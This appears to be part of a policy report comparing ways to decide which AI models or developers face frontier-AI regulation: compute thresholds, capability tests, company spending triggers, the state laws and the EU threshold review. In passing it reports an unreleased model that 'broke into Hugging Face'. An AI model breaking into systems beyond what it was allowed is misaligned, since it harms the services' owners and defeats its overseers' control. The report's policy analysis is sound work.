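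Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers for several reasons. Experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Rules meant to help governments learn about risks early can't do that if the rules apply only after somebody has demonstrated the danger. Most seriously, a developer that takes on new duties whenever it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

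The last objection is strong if the trigger depends on the developer's own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published the test results behind their classifications, and a law that punished them for doing so would be perverse. The objection is much weaker if government institutes do the testing. British and American officials tested GLM-5.2 without relying on Z.ai's results, because anyone could download the model.

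Timing is harder to fix. Both institutes published their results in July 2026, a month after Z.ai released the weights. A designation at that point could have required Z.ai to assess the model and report incidents, but Z.ai could not have recalled the copies. A late designation is still useful for a closed model because the company can restrict access. Officials would need to test an open-weight model before its release, so they would need some earlier trigger to learn that it exists.

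Although Ball and Ramakrishnan have reservations about capability triggers, they think it might be reasonable to impose duties on a developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if legislators write the rule carefully. The Commission could use designation in much this way for models below its compute threshold.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that this is only an illustration and that legislators could choose a different amount or count only compute spending.

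They compare AI with finance and medicines. A regulator can approve a drug before sale because the product changes little afterwards. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank, so governments mostly supervise banks as institutions. They think leading AI developers are more like banks, for these reasons:

1. Some risks don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems.
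2. Several models can be more dangerous together than separately. A developer might run hundreds of small models at once, each of them below any compute threshold.
3. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to update the trigger as often.
4. Officials would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. They could require the company to report regularly on everything it trains, stores or runs.

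The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this argument. OpenAI could argue that the EU's duties did not apply to a model it never planned to sell, but a company trigger would cover the model anyway. It would also cover GPT-5.6 Luna, which is hard to place above or below the US threshold, because it would apply to everything OpenAI makes.

The results for the four models are less impressive. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at $9 billion in 2025, so the trigger would easily have covered GPT-5. It would also have covered Meta, and therefore Llama 3.1 405B. This is a smaller problem than a false alarm under a model threshold, because the trigger does not assess whether that model is dangerous.

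A $1 billion spending trigger would probably have missed DeepSeek. DeepSeek's published costs for V3's pre-training and R1's later training total about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the company must have spent more, but reaching $1 billion would have taken almost 180 times as much. Z.ai is also much smaller than OpenAI, so the trigger would probably have missed it too.

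Companies might try to avoid the trigger by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They add that evasion would be obvious because so few companies can claim to lead AI development. This seems right, and an affiliate rule like the one in SB 53 would make evasion even harder.

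They say less about dangerous models from companies below the trigger, and admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They think legislators could write a second set of company rules if there were only a few such companies, but doubt that the number would stay small. Because restrictions on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international agreement, they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. Their main defence of the company trigger is that the leading developers would still need special rules even if many smaller companies had dangerous models. That is a good reason to adopt it alongside another trigger, but it doesn't address GLM-5.2.

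### How the four models come out

| Trigger | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10^25 | captured | not captured | probably captured | probably not captured |
| US threshold, 10^26 | not captured | not captured | undecidable | not captured |
| A tenth of the largest known run | captured | narrowly not captured | undecidable | not captured |
| Ord's two thresholds | not captured | captured | captured | almost certainly captured |
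| Capability close to the best models | possibly captured | probably captured at release | captured | unclear |
| Tested danger | not captured | probably not captured | captured, as a precaution | captured for hacking, after release |
| Company spending above $1 billion | captured | probably not captured | captured | probably not captured |

Two thresholds and direct tests of danger do best. But four models are a small sample, and only GLM-5.2 came out after Ord made his suggestion in October 2025. Capturing R1 is weak evidence for a rule designed with models like R1 in mind. The table also leaves out the harmless models that a threshold of 10^24 would catch, and catching them is that threshold's main drawback.

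A low compute threshold and tests would work better together. Officials can use the threshold to learn about a model before its release, but they need tests to find out whether it is dangerous, and they can run those tests only if they know which models to test. A company trigger would also cover the leading developers' unreleased models, but would do little about open-weight models from smaller companies.

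### What the states enacted

American state legislators kept the 2023 compute threshold and added a test of company size. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

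The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's almost word for word.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Operations that count | original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | same | same |
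| Revenue test for the fuller duties | more than $500 million a year, with affiliates | same | same |
| Distillation | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Under the counting rule, a developer must add the compute from a model's later training to that of its original run, so reinforcement learning can push the total over 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's proposed rule had left open whether later training counted. None of the definitions mentions synthetic data or the compute used to train a teacher model.

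According to JD Supra, New York's original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule.

The repealed rule would probably not have changed the result for any of the four models. R1's published training cost of $5.6 million was just over the rule's limit, but the OpenAI models it might have learned from in 2024 were probably below 10^26. Anthropic's February 2026 accusations about the copying of Claude did not name Z.ai. The rule would have fitted that alleged copying better, but New York would have had to prove both that it took place and that the copied model was above the threshold.

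The revenue test determines how much a developer has to do. In California, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires these larger companies to hire independent auditors every year, a requirement that Latham & Watkins describe as a first in the United States.

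This combination is close to a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step, in which training one large model brings the whole company under the rules. It also covers some activity before a release. The California Legislature defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a model above the threshold, and it requires larger frontier developers to summarise the risks of using such models internally, normally every three months. But a company must still have a model above 10^26, so the laws give the same results for the four models as the original US threshold.

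California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions in the state's law, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour another compute or revenue threshold over capability tests, which developers can't finish before training. From 2028, New York's regulator will also report on possible updates, and according to Cooley it has broad powers to make its own rules.

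### The EU's review of its threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without reopening the AI Act. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note placed the criteria for systemic risk among the lower-priority items, but it was unclear whether the Commission was postponing these beyond 2026.

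A review of the figure was planned, but in April the Commission had still not committed to updating it. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, so a threshold that changed halfway through a run could give them unexpected duties.

The EU amended other parts of the act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but none of the changes listed in Mondaq's legal update affects the compute threshold. The update also gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on the scope of the rules for general-purpose AI. That is probably an error in the year rather than a reference to a revision, because the Commission published its guidelines on that subject on 18 July 2025.

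If the Commission has to choose, it seems to have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order, judging by the four models. A higher threshold would reduce its workload and remove false alarms such as Llama 3.1 405B, but it would not capture GLM-5.2. To cover that model, the Commission would need clear criteria for designating models that are dangerous but not among the most advanced.
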